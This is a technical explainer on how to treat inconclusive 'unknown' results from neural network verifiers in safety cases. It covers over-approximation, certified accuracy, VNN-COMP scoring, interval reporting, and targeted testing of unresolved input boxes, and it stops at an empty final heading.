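# Treating inconclusive verification results as evidence in AI safety cases

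## What does a verifier mean by "unknown", and what is a safety case?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a network has a given property on every input in a given set. Testing checks the network on only a sample of inputs. A verifier, the program that carries out the proof, works on whole regions of inputs at once, and on a small network it can settle questions that testing never could. It returns "proved", "violated", or, if it can't settle the question, "unknown".

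Engineers use verification results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The conclusion of a safety case has to cover the whole system, including the parts of the input domain for which the verifier returned "unknown". What engineers may conclude about those parts depends on what caused the verifier to return that result.

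### The verification problem and its three verdicts

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write it as a single formula in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*: for every input x, if x satisfies a precondition P, then the network's output f(x) satisfies a postcondition Q. The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the relative speeds, and return one of five pieces of advice. One property its engineers specified is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Another common property is local robustness, which means that the network makes the same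 decision for a given input and every input within a set distance of it.

"Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the set. "Violated" means that at least one input, called a counterexample, breaks it. "Unknown" means that the verifier has established neither. The formal definition in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) attaches a guarantee to each of the first two verdicts but none to the third. Usage varies a little, which matters when reading a verifier's log. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes methods that return "violated" when an approximate calculation fails to confirm the property, even though the property may hold, so a "violated" verdict is conclusive only when there is a concrete counterexample.

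A property either holds or doesn't, so an unknown verdict is a fact about one tool's run, with one method and one time budget. In Roy, Antony and colleagues' *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the standard language for posing verification problems, a query describes a counterexample. The query is satisfiable if a counterexample exists and unsatisfiable if none does. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) report in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that an earlier verifier, Reluplex, timed out after more than five days on a security property that their own verifier, ReluVal, proved within four hours.

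A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if it would always reach "proved" or "violated" given unlimited time and memory. Soundness is what matters for a safety argument. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a weaker definition of completeness, under which a method only has to return "true" for every true property. They point out that a plain search for counterexamples is then complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. A "true" from such a search is very weak evidence that the property holds, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

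Bugs can also make a theoretically sound verifier unsound in practice. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks do not find, then ran leading verifiers on them. Three well-established tools had bugs that made them "prove" false properties.

A second problem is that most verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior changes with the precision or order of such operations, and every verifier they tested missed the change. *VNN-LIB 2.0* addresses this by requiring whoever writes a query to state explicitly when a real-number analysis is enough. A "proved" verdict therefore also depends on conditions, though these are much easier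 to write down than the meaning of an "unknown".

### How a true property can come back unknown

Exact methods for verifying networks exist, but they scale badly, so most verifiers calculate an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can give and usually others that it can't. If everything in this set satisfies the property, so does the network. If something in it breaks the property, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that break it.

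The simplest over-approximation is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and we want to check whether its output is at most 0.6. The network has two neurons, each of which computes ReLU(x), meaning x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is the first neuron minus the second, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. But each neuron has the range 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an output range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The upper end is above 0.6, so the verdict is unknown.

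The error arises because interval arithmetic lets the two neurons take different values at the same time, although both depend on the same x. Wang and colleagues discuss this as the dependency problem. Narrower input intervals reduce the error. Splitting the interval at 0.5 gives both neurons a range only 0.5 wide on each half, so the calculated output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. These bounds satisfy the property on both halves, which proves it for the whole interval.

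If the second neuron is changed so that the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x), each neuron still ranges from 0 to 1, the calculated output still runs from −1 to 1, and the verdict is still unknown. But the property is now false, because the output is 1 at x = 1.

| Inputs | Range for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | Verdict | Range for ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | unknown | −1 to 1 | unknown |
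| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | proved | −1 to 0 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | proved | 0 to 1 | unknown |

On these inputs the second network computes 2x − 1, which exceeds 0.6 for every x above 0.8, a fifth of the domain. Its initial calculated range was exact, while the first network's was far too wide. Both networks have the same numbers and the same "unknown" in the first row of the table, so someone who sees only that row can't tell whether the property holds everywhere or fails on 20% of inputs.

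Branch and bound automates the splitting. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each of those, repeating this until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. As *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains, the approximate method used to calculate the bounds is fast and sound but raises false alarms, and each split makes them rarer. A split may divide the input range, as above, or separate the active and inactive states of a single ReLU neuron.

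Tighter bounds can replace many splits. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy steering network, where the property to prove is that the steering angle is at most 20. Plain intervals give an output range of 0 to 22, which is inconclusive. Splitting the input ranges in half tightens this to 2 to 20, just enough for a proof. Tracking each neuron as a formula in the inputs, instead of as a range, gives 6 to 16 without any splitting.

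They also prove that repeated halving reaches any desired precision in a finite number of steps, but that number can be impractically large. Halving each of 20 inputs once produces 2²⁰ boxes, more than a million, and an image has thousands of inputs. Branch and bound also does not guarantee completeness by itself. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that a verifier can consider every possible sub-problem with sound bounds and still leave some undecided.

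Without splitting, the limits are even stricter. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a valid robustness property around those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They add that for ordinarily trained image networks, verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. Some of the remaining images may not be robust, since the attacks may have missed counterexamples. Still, "unknown" is a normal result for a network trained without verification in mind.

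### Other sources of an unknown

Loose bounds are one of several causes of an unknown result. cvc5, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, attaches a reason to each unknown result. Its *UnknownExplanation* page lists the possible reasons, which include an incomplete procedure, a time limit, a memory limit and an unsupported feature, as well as an entry for no specific reason.

Neural network verification is less careful about the distinction. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the rules of the field's annual contest, which awards 10 points for a correct verdict, takes away 150 for an incorrect one and gives 0 for a timeout, a runtime error or an unknown, all in one category. This is reasonable for ranking tools. It discards information that the author of a safety case would want, because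 the causes call for different remedies:

- With loose bounds, the verifier analyzed the whole region and the result was too coarse. Tighter bounds or more splitting may decide it.
- With a time or memory limit, the analysis stopped partway, and a longer run or a bigger machine may finish it. In the competition the timeout is even part of the definition of a problem instance.
- With an unsupported operation, the tool may have analyzed nothing. The verdict then carries no information about the network, and the remedy is another tool or a rewritten layer.

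In branch and bound, the first two causes are connected because loose bounds force more splits, which use up the time, and the log records a timeout. An author who wants to know whether more computing time would help needs to look at how the bounds were changing when the run ended, which the verdict alone does not show.

### Safety cases

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that must convincingly show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this definition from the British Ministry of Defence and traces the history of safety cases. The United Kingdom formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the aerospace, car and health care industries have since adopted them. Among developers of the most capable AI systems, Anthropic and Google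 DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of parts in a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. People who write safety cases often set these parts out in a graphical notation and record reasons for doubt, known as defeaters, next to the parts they affect.

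For the aircraft network, the claim might be that it never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The evidence is the verifier's output. The argument has to show that the verifier is sound, that the formula given to it expresses the claim, and that the network on board computes the same function as the network in the proof. People tend to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published safety case for a frontier AI system that links evidence directly to a claim with no argument between them.

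Even a complete set of proofs would leave out much of a safety case. Formal verification can support low-level claims, such as a network's local robustness on given inputs, but Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) say in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that it cannot justify the safety of the overall system on its own. The safety case still needs an argument that robustness around those inputs makes accidents unlikely in use.

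An incomplete set of proofs has a more basic defect. The claim in the aircraft example covers all inputs of a certain kind, so one exception makes it false. Proofs for 94% of those inputs establish only that the property holds for that 94%. Any exception would be among the remaining inputs, so even a high percentage of proved inputs leaves the original claim open.

### Ten thousand boxes

In a hypothetical case, an engineer divides a network's input domain into 10,000 boxes of equal size and runs a sound verifier on each. The verifier proves the property on 9,400 boxes, returns "unknown" on the other 600, and finds no counterexamples.

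Any input that violates the property must lie in one of the 600 boxes, so violations occupy at most 6% of the domain by volume. We don't know whether any violations exist. Each unresolved box may resemble the first toy network, where the property held throughout, or the second, where it failed on a fifth of the inputs. The absence of counterexamples is some evidence that the property holds, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was, and Zhou and colleagues showed that counterexamples can exist where standard attacks find none.

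The unresolved boxes fill 6% of the volume, but the share of real inputs that fall in them depends on the operational profile. This is the probability distribution of inputs in use, which Zhao and colleagues use to weight a network's errors. If the system works mostly in one corner of the domain and the unresolved boxes cluster there, they could contain half of all inputs. The share could be close to zero if the boxes cover combinations of speed and distance that hardly ever occur.

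The engineer can respond to the 600 boxes in three ways. The first is to count them as failures and claim safety only where there is a proof. The second is to cover the gap they leave with testing, a runtime monitor or a backup system. The third is to treat the verification results as partial evidence and estimate the probability that the property holds, or the risk that remains if it does not.

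## Should an unknown verdict be counted as a failure?

Whether an unknown verdict should count as a failure depends on what the count is for. In a count of inputs with proofs, an unknown is as bad as a counterexample, because neither input has a proof. A description of how the network behaves has to separate the two, because the property may hold on many of the unresolved inputs. Certified accuracy, the field's usual measure, suits claims about which inputs have proofs, but people often read it as a description of the network's behavior.

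### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust. Inputs with an unknown verdict do not count toward this share, and neither do inputs with a counterexample.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, define an earlier measure, adversarial accuracy, as the share of the test set for which no allowed change to the input causes a misclassification. This measure has no unknowns because it depends only on the network, not on the verifier. They determined it exactly for one classifier of handwritten digits by finding a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and a proof for the rest. They also noted that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of the questions.

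In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an exact solver ten minutes per image. If it timed out, they tried a less computationally demanding approximate calculation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as attackable. They acknowledged that their "verified error rate", which is 100% minus the certified accuracy, might therefore be higher than the true one.

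Later researchers kept the convention. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, count only the inputs on which the network is provably robust. They define robustness against the correct label, so a misclassified image never counts as robust.

### Scoring the verifier instead of the network

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, uses a different convention because it ranks tools. The table sets its points beside certified accuracy.

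| Verdict | Effect on certified accuracy | VNN-COMP points |
|---|---|---|
| "Proved", and true | counts | 10 |
| "Violated", with a valid counterexample | does not count | 10 |
| Unknown | does not count | 0 |
| "Proved", but false | counts, if nobody notices | −150, if another tool finds a counterexample |

Suppose a tool can't decide a problem and guesses "proved", with probability p of being right. Its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150, which is above zero only if p is greater than 93.75%. Below that probability, the tool scores better on average by returning "unknown".

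Two cases in the 2026 results are close to this threshold. On 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, Ladner and colleagues credit the tool nnenum with 841 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, so 94.0% of its answers were right, and it scored 310 points. NeuralSAT solved more problems, 963, but got 86 wrong. With 91.8% of its answers right, it scored −3,270 points and would have done better by returning "unknown" every time. A single error can also decide a ranking. On 60 problems that test soundness, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the competition, solved 59 and got the other one wrong, for 440 points. Vibecheck solved 53, left seven undecided and came first with 530.

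The 93.75% figure holds only if somebody catches every wrong answer, and the organizers usually don't know the true answers. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, and if no tool can, a "proved" verdict stands. If other tools catch a false "proved" with probability d, the expected score of a guess becomes 10 − 160(1 − p)d. With d at one half, that score is positive when p exceeds 87.5%.

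One entrant, SobolBox, comes close to guessing. It samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports that the property holds if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it received credit for 204 of them, and the organizers marked only two of its answers wrong.

The results of the 2025 competition depended on how strictly the organizers checked counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports two sets of scores, one accepting only exact violations and one allowing a tolerance of one millionth. Under the exact rule, SobolBox had 1,122 accepted "proved" verdicts and 55 wrong answers, together worth a net 2,970 points. With the tolerance, 382 of those verdicts were counted as wrong, and the net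 fell to −58,150. The 2026 organizers compromised by letting a near-miss counterexample earn points but not overturn another tool's proof.

VNN-COMP puts the burden of proof on whoever reports a violation, while a safety case puts it on whoever claims safety. The competition does this because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, whereas a "proved" verdict usually comes with nothing to check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Until tools supply them, whoever writes a safety case should treat an unrefuted "proved" verdict from an unsound tool as an unknown.

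The penalty is also mild by safety standards. An engineer who accepts at most one false "proved" verdict in 10,000 would need a penalty 9,999 times the reward, or 99,990 points instead of 150.

### Six networks and 60,000 tasks

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed a set of problems called Challenging Certified Training. The study behind it, published in Ladner and colleagues' report, shows how much the treatment of unknown verdicts can matter.

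The study covers six image classifiers, all produced by certified training, a family of methods that optimize a network so that verifiers can prove it robust. Three have a standard seven-layer design, and three are wider versions of it. They classify images from CIFAR-10, which has small color pictures in ten classes, or TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means each color value in the image may change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

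Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out without a verdict. Those timeouts add up to about 832 hours of running time.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for the true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 66.04–72.62% |
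| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 28.35–32.36% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For each image, the verifier proves robustness, finds a counterexample that disproves it, or times out. The true share of robust images is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts.

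The addition is valid only if both percentages refer to all 10,000 images and certified accuracy leaves out misclassified ones. The benchmark builds on Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's paper, and the definition there meets both conditions. The calculation also assumes that the verifier made no errors and that timeouts were the only unknowns. Any memory failures would raise the upper ends.

At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which network looks better depends on how timeouts are counted. The standard network leads by 5.76 points on certified accuracy, which counts timeouts as failures. The wide network leads by 1.99 points if every timeout counts as robust. If timeouts are excluded, the two are nearly tied, at 70.69% for the standard network and 70.36% for the wide one.

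Correctly classified images that have a counterexample make up 10.92% of the test set for the standard network (83.54 − 72.62) and 10.76% for the wide one (85.37 − 74.61). By this measure the two are about equally easy to attack, and the wide network is also more accurate on unaltered images. Its lower certified accuracy comes entirely from images on which the verifier timed out. If the property holds for the same share of those images in both networks, the wide one is more robust whenever that share is above 74%.

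In the other two pairs, the ranking is the same whether all the timeouts fail or all hold, although the ranges still overlap. Finding out how often width has this effect would take more evidence than a single pair of networks.

All of these figures are for a test set. With 10,000 images, the usual 95% sampling margin is about one percentage point either way. At radius 2/255, the timeouts create far more uncertainty than that.

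### The case for counting unknowns as failures

The main argument for counting an unknown verdict as a failure is that the developer should have to produce the evidence. The developer wants to deploy the system and chose its design, the verifier and the time limit. A reviewer usually controls none of these. Counting unknown verdicts against the developer puts the burden on the party that can try to resolve them, by running the verifier longer, buying a better one or changing the network.

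Counting unknowns as passes would reward developers for weak verification. A verifier that returned "unknown" on every input would give every network a perfect score. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 11 violations on 60 problems drawn from Kaulen's six networks, and the tool NNV found three. If unknowns counted as passes, a developer who used α,β-CROWN could report 49 robust images out of 60, and one who used NNV could report 57. Counting unknowns as failures removes this incentive, because a weaker tool can then only lower the score.

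The same reasoning applies to a network's design. A developer who chooses a network that no tool can analyze should not get the same credit as a developer who has proofs.

If the verifier is sound, counting unknown verdicts as failures never overstates robust accuracy on the test set. The wide network's true robust accuracy there is at least the certified 60.28%, and could be up to 14.33 points higher.

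These arguments are strong on what a developer may claim, but weaker on other questions. The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence, but it doesn't make missing evidence count as evidence of a violation. A developer who lacks a proof for some inputs might still support a claim about them with testing or a runtime monitor, and that support would not count under a rule that records those inputs as violations.

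The objection to unverifiable designs has a similar limit, because a later tool may verify a network that an earlier one could not. ReluVal, for example, proved a property on which Reluplex had timed out. A reviewer can fairly reply that a deployment decision has to rest on the proofs available at the time. That justifies withholding credit for now, but it doesn't show that the design is bad.

Counting unknown verdicts as failures errs in a safe direction only when the claim is about one system. A comparison subtracts one uncertain number from another, so the result can be wrong in either direction. Someone who picks the standard network at radius 2/255 for its certified accuracy may be choosing the less robust network, by as much as 8.57 points.

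### The case against

Counting unknowns as failures overstates how often a network is known to fail. For the wide network at 2/255, 39.72% of the test images lack a proof of robustness, but only 25.39% are misclassified or have a counterexample, so reading the first figure as a failure rate overstates the known failures by more than half. This is arguably a labeling problem, since "not certified" accurately describes the 39.72%, and Gowal and colleagues warned that their error rate might be too high. But readers tend to miss that warning when a summary gives the number alone.

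The convention may also push developers towards networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. Kaulen and colleagues say that certified training generally produces networks that do far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. They also give examples of the trade-off within one training method, SABR. One SABR network for CIFAR-10 has a standard accuracy of 81.96% and a certified accuracy of 64.11%, while another has 79.90% and 64.49%. A developer who looks only at certified accuracy would choose the second, giving up 2.06 percentage points of standard accuracy to gain 0.38 points of certified accuracy.

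Certified accuracy puts some limit on this, since it can never exceed standard accuracy. As a fuller remedy, Kaulen and colleagues propose publishing the whole set of best available trade-offs and letting users choose among them. They also want researchers to aim for networks that are easy to verify, instead of gaining a few more proofs with ever longer time limits. This makes sense for a safety engineer, because a slightly less accurate network about which far more is known may well be the better choice, as long as the engineer understands the trade-off.

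The most serious objection to counting unknown verdicts as failures is that the resulting number depends on the verifier as well as the network. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce two published certified accuracies for a CIFAR-10 network with a standard accuracy of 80.11%. A fast incomplete method gave 51.35%, and complete verification gave 63.24%. This gap of almost 12 points is larger than many reported differences between training methods. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) lists differing certification methods among the reasons published results are hard to compare.

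The choice of tool can also favor particular networks. Gowal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which networks trained against one verification procedure were easy to verify only with that procedure. They used an exact solver to make their own comparison fairer.

The time limit matters in the same way, though perhaps less than one would expect. When Kaulen and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs for each training method stayed largely the same. For one method, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. A sound verifier with more time can only add proofs, so the figure from a short limit is lower but still valid. However, these comparisons used networks of the same design. When they compared designs of different sizes under a 300-second limit, they warned that the limit might favor the smaller ones. The ranking of the two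 CIFAR-10 networks above was in doubt in this comparison.

A developer can answer much of this objection by stating the tool, its version, the hardware and the time limit next to every certified accuracy. Readers then know what produced the number, though not how much of it is due to the network.

### Reporting an interval

The simplest alternative is to publish the counts of all three verdicts, or the interval that follows from them. The lower end assumes the property fails on every unknown, and the upper end assumes it holds on every one. For the wide network, the interval is 60.28–74.61%.

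Kaulen's 60 competition problems show how such an interval varies between tools. He drew ten images from each of the six networks and deliberately included hard ones, including 18 that had timed out in his own study, so the results are a poor guide to typical images. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the tools that made no errors.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Possible number of robust images |
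|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 | 27–49 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 | 22–49 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 | 16–56 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 | 6–50 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 | 0–49 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 56 | 0–56 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 57 | 0–57 |

If every unknown counts as a failure, the same 60 problems yield anywhere from 0 to 27 robust images, depending on the tool. The intervals are compatible because they all allow a true number between 27 and 49, though weaker tools give wider intervals.

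The upper end is also easier to establish than the lower end. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack, calculates bounds once without splitting, and stops. It found as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved nothing. On these problems, a simple attack was enough to match the best upper end in the table, while the lower end required the most advanced verifiers available.

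An attack can lower the upper end of a robust accuracy interval even when no complete verifier has run. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published CIFAR-10 network and measured a standard accuracy of 80.04%. Without any attack, that would be the upper end, since a misclassified image can't be robust. Attacking the correctly classified images lowered it to 68.76%, and a fast incomplete verifier set the lower end at 50.09%. The 18.67 points between the two ends are images on which both the attack and the proof failed. A stronger attack might lower the upper end further, but the lower end doesn't rise when an attack fails.

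An interval separates how much the developer has proved from how much the developer has shown to be false. It doesn't show where between those bounds the true value lies, and it gives no reason to favor the midpoint. It also can't establish a claim about every input while some verdicts are unknown.

The engineer with 10,000 boxes would report in the safety case that 9,400 were proved, none were violated and 600 were unresolved, and would state the verifier and the time limit. Any claim about those 600 boxes needs a different kind of evidence.

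## Can testing cover the inputs a verifier leaves unresolved?

Testing can find violations in the unresolved boxes, and it is far more efficient when it concentrates on those boxes instead of the whole domain. But it can't prove that a box contains no violation, because even a thorough search can miss one.

People who verify ordinary software faced this problem earlier and worked out how to use a testing tool to check the cases a proof left unresolved.

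### Handing over an unfinished proof

A software model checker explores a program's possible runs to check that none breaks an assertion, a condition the programmer has written into the code. When the tool runs out of time or memory, the user usually learns nothing from its partial work. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) proposed that the tool should always output a condition describing the behavior it has proved safe. A second tool can then take this condition as input and work only on the remaining behavior.

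One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first branch runs a loop a million times and asserts that the counter has reached a million. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and asserts that the result is at least 5. An analysis based on linear formulas proves the first branch easily but can't handle the multiplication. An analysis that tracks concrete values can prove the second branch but would have to step through the loop a million times to prove the first. Neither can verify the program alone. If the first analysis passes its condition to the second, the second only has to check the multiplication, and together they prove the whole program safe.

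It also helps to know what the tool never analyzed. *Model Checker Execution Reports* (Castaño, Braberman and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that fills an array with 20 numbers and then tests a function on it. A run limited to three passes through each loop finds no error, but it never gets past the loop that fills the array, so it never reaches the function. The reports that Castaño and colleagues propose list where the analysis stopped and which behaviors it covered exhaustively. They suggest that a user could cite the exhaustive part in a dependability case, which is similar to a safety case.

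Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim (2015), in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!*, turned the unproved part of a program into a separate program, the residual program, which any standard testing tool can run. In their example, a flag decides how the program calculates its result, r. If the flag is set, r is 1 when x is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If the flag is not set, the program calculates r from the remainder of x divided by 2. A final assertion requires r to be at least 0. Suppose the verifier has proved only the runs in which the flag is set.

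The verifier's condition is a small diagram of states, one of which means that everything from there on is safe. The construction steps through the original program and the diagram together, so each position in the residual program pairs a position in the original with a state in the diagram. An instruction enters the residual program only if both the original program and the diagram allow it, and the residual program stops as soon as the diagram reaches the safe state. In the example, a set flag leads straight to the safe state, so the residual program consists of the check on the flag, the remainder calculation and the assertion.

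Czech and colleagues prove that the original program is safe exactly when the residual program is. If a run breaks an assertion in the original, the verifier has not proved that run safe, so the residual program still contains it. Every run of the residual program also follows a run of the original, so any error found in the residual program is real. The theorem assumes that the verifier's condition is correct. It doesn't provide a way to establish that the residual program is safe, and passing a set of tests normally isn't enough to do so.

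They also tried slicing, a simpler construction that keeps only the statements that can affect an assertion with an incomplete proof. If the slice is safe, so is the original program, but the original may be safe even when the slice is not.

The measured savings were mixed. Across seven small programs, testing the complete programs took 131 test cases. Testing the slices took 93, or 29% fewer, but testing the residual programs took 179, or 37% more. The verifier had often unrolled loops before it stopped, and the residual programs contained all the unrolled copies. Building the slices and residual programs also took time, so testing the complete program was fastest for four of the seven.

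The verifier in the experiment assumed that integers never overflow, but some of the programs did contain overflow errors. The testing tool found these errors when the code it received included them, so leaving "proved" code out of the tests can hide a real fault. A neural network verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can cause the same problem, so it makes sense to test the deployed network on some inputs from the proved boxes too. ACT, a tool in the 2026 verification competition, uses such tests to check the verifier itself. Ladner and colleagues report that it runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the calculated bounds. An output outside the bounds shows that the verifier is unsound.

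### From residual programs to unresolved boxes

*Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (Beyer and Wehrheim, 2019) surveys many ways for tools to exchange partial results and notes that the approach is not limited to software. The approach is even simpler for a neural network whose input domain is divided into boxes, because each box is already a complete verification problem. The counterpart of the residual program is then the list of boxes without a proof. If the verifier is sound, the property holds on the whole domain exactly when it holds on every box in that list.

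An engineer can work through the list as follows:

1. Run the verifier on every box and drop the boxes it proves.
2. Attack each remaining box. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random input and moves it step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, pulling it back whenever it leaves the box. If this produces a counterexample, the claim about the whole domain is false.
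3. Split the boxes that survived, run the verifier on the pieces and drop the pieces it proves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes are left or time runs out, then report the remaining boxes and the attacks they survived.

Progress should be measured by the volume left unresolved, because the number of unresolved boxes can rise while their total volume shrinks. Suppose the engineer with 600 unresolved boxes out of 10,000 splits each one in half, and the verifier proves 500 of the 1,200 halves. There are now 700 unresolved boxes instead of 600, but they fill 3.5% of the domain instead of 6%.

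This procedure suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft network, which has five. When a network has thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on neuron states instead. Each piece is then the set of inputs for which certain neurons are active and others inactive, and a standard attack has no simple way to stay inside such a set. So the tester may have to attack the whole original region again, including the parts already proved.

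### Why tests should not be spread evenly

The verifier has removed every box it could prove, so all the violations are in the unresolved boxes. This means the unresolved boxes are not a random sample of the domain, and violations take up a larger share of them after each round of splitting.

The second toy network from the first section, where the property fails for every x above 0.8, shows this. Before any splitting, violations fill 20% of the unresolved region. After one split, only the interval from 0.5 to 1 is unresolved, and violations fill 40% of it. After a second split, the verifier proves the property from 0.5 to 0.75, and violations fill 80% of the remaining interval, from 0.75 to 1.

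Violations can lie only in the part of the domain that the verifier left unresolved. If that part is 6% of the domain, about 60 of every 1,000 tests spread evenly over the domain fall there, and the other 940 recheck inputs the verifier has already covered. Suppose violations fill 1% of the unresolved region, or 0.06% of the domain. The chance that 1,000 evenly spread tests all pass is then about 55%, compared with about 0.004% if all 1,000 fall in the unresolved region. A high pass rate over the whole domain is therefore very weak evidence about the unresolved region.

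Some unresolved boxes deserve more tests than others. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score each unresolved piece by how likely it seems to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · (depth / K) + (1 − λ) · (p / p_min)

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the piece, and K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network. The term p is the verifier's bound for the piece, which is negative if the over-approximation allows a violation, and p_min is the lowest such bound. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Depth matters because each split makes the over-approximation more accurate, so a negative bound that persists after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm. A more negative bound matters because the piece is further from a proof.

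In Fukuda and colleagues' worked example, the bound for the whole problem is −2.7, which turns out to be a false alarm, and the two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Ordinary branch and bound examines the descendants of both halves. Their method examines the half with −2.65 first and finds a real counterexample with two fewer calls to the verifier. On 552 problems with images of digits and small color pictures, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as existing verifiers. Large gains are likely mainly where a counterexample exists, because a true property must be proved for every piece, whatever the order.

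The score is a heuristic for ordering work, not a probability. If it ranks the pieces badly, a fixed search order can waste the whole time budget. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* therefore includes a randomized version, which explores the pieces in a different order when rerun with a different seed. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the task as finding the point in each sequence of splits where the verdict changes from unproved to proved. Bounds mostly improve along a sequence, so the pieces beyond that point are very likely provable too.

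When a guided search runs out of time, some of the pieces it leaves unresolved have already been split repeatedly, while others had low scores and were barely searched. The log marks both as "unknown", but the engineer needs to tell them apart for the safety case. The barely searched pieces may only need more time, while the repeatedly split ones should get the heaviest attacks.

### A staged pipeline for aircraft maintenance

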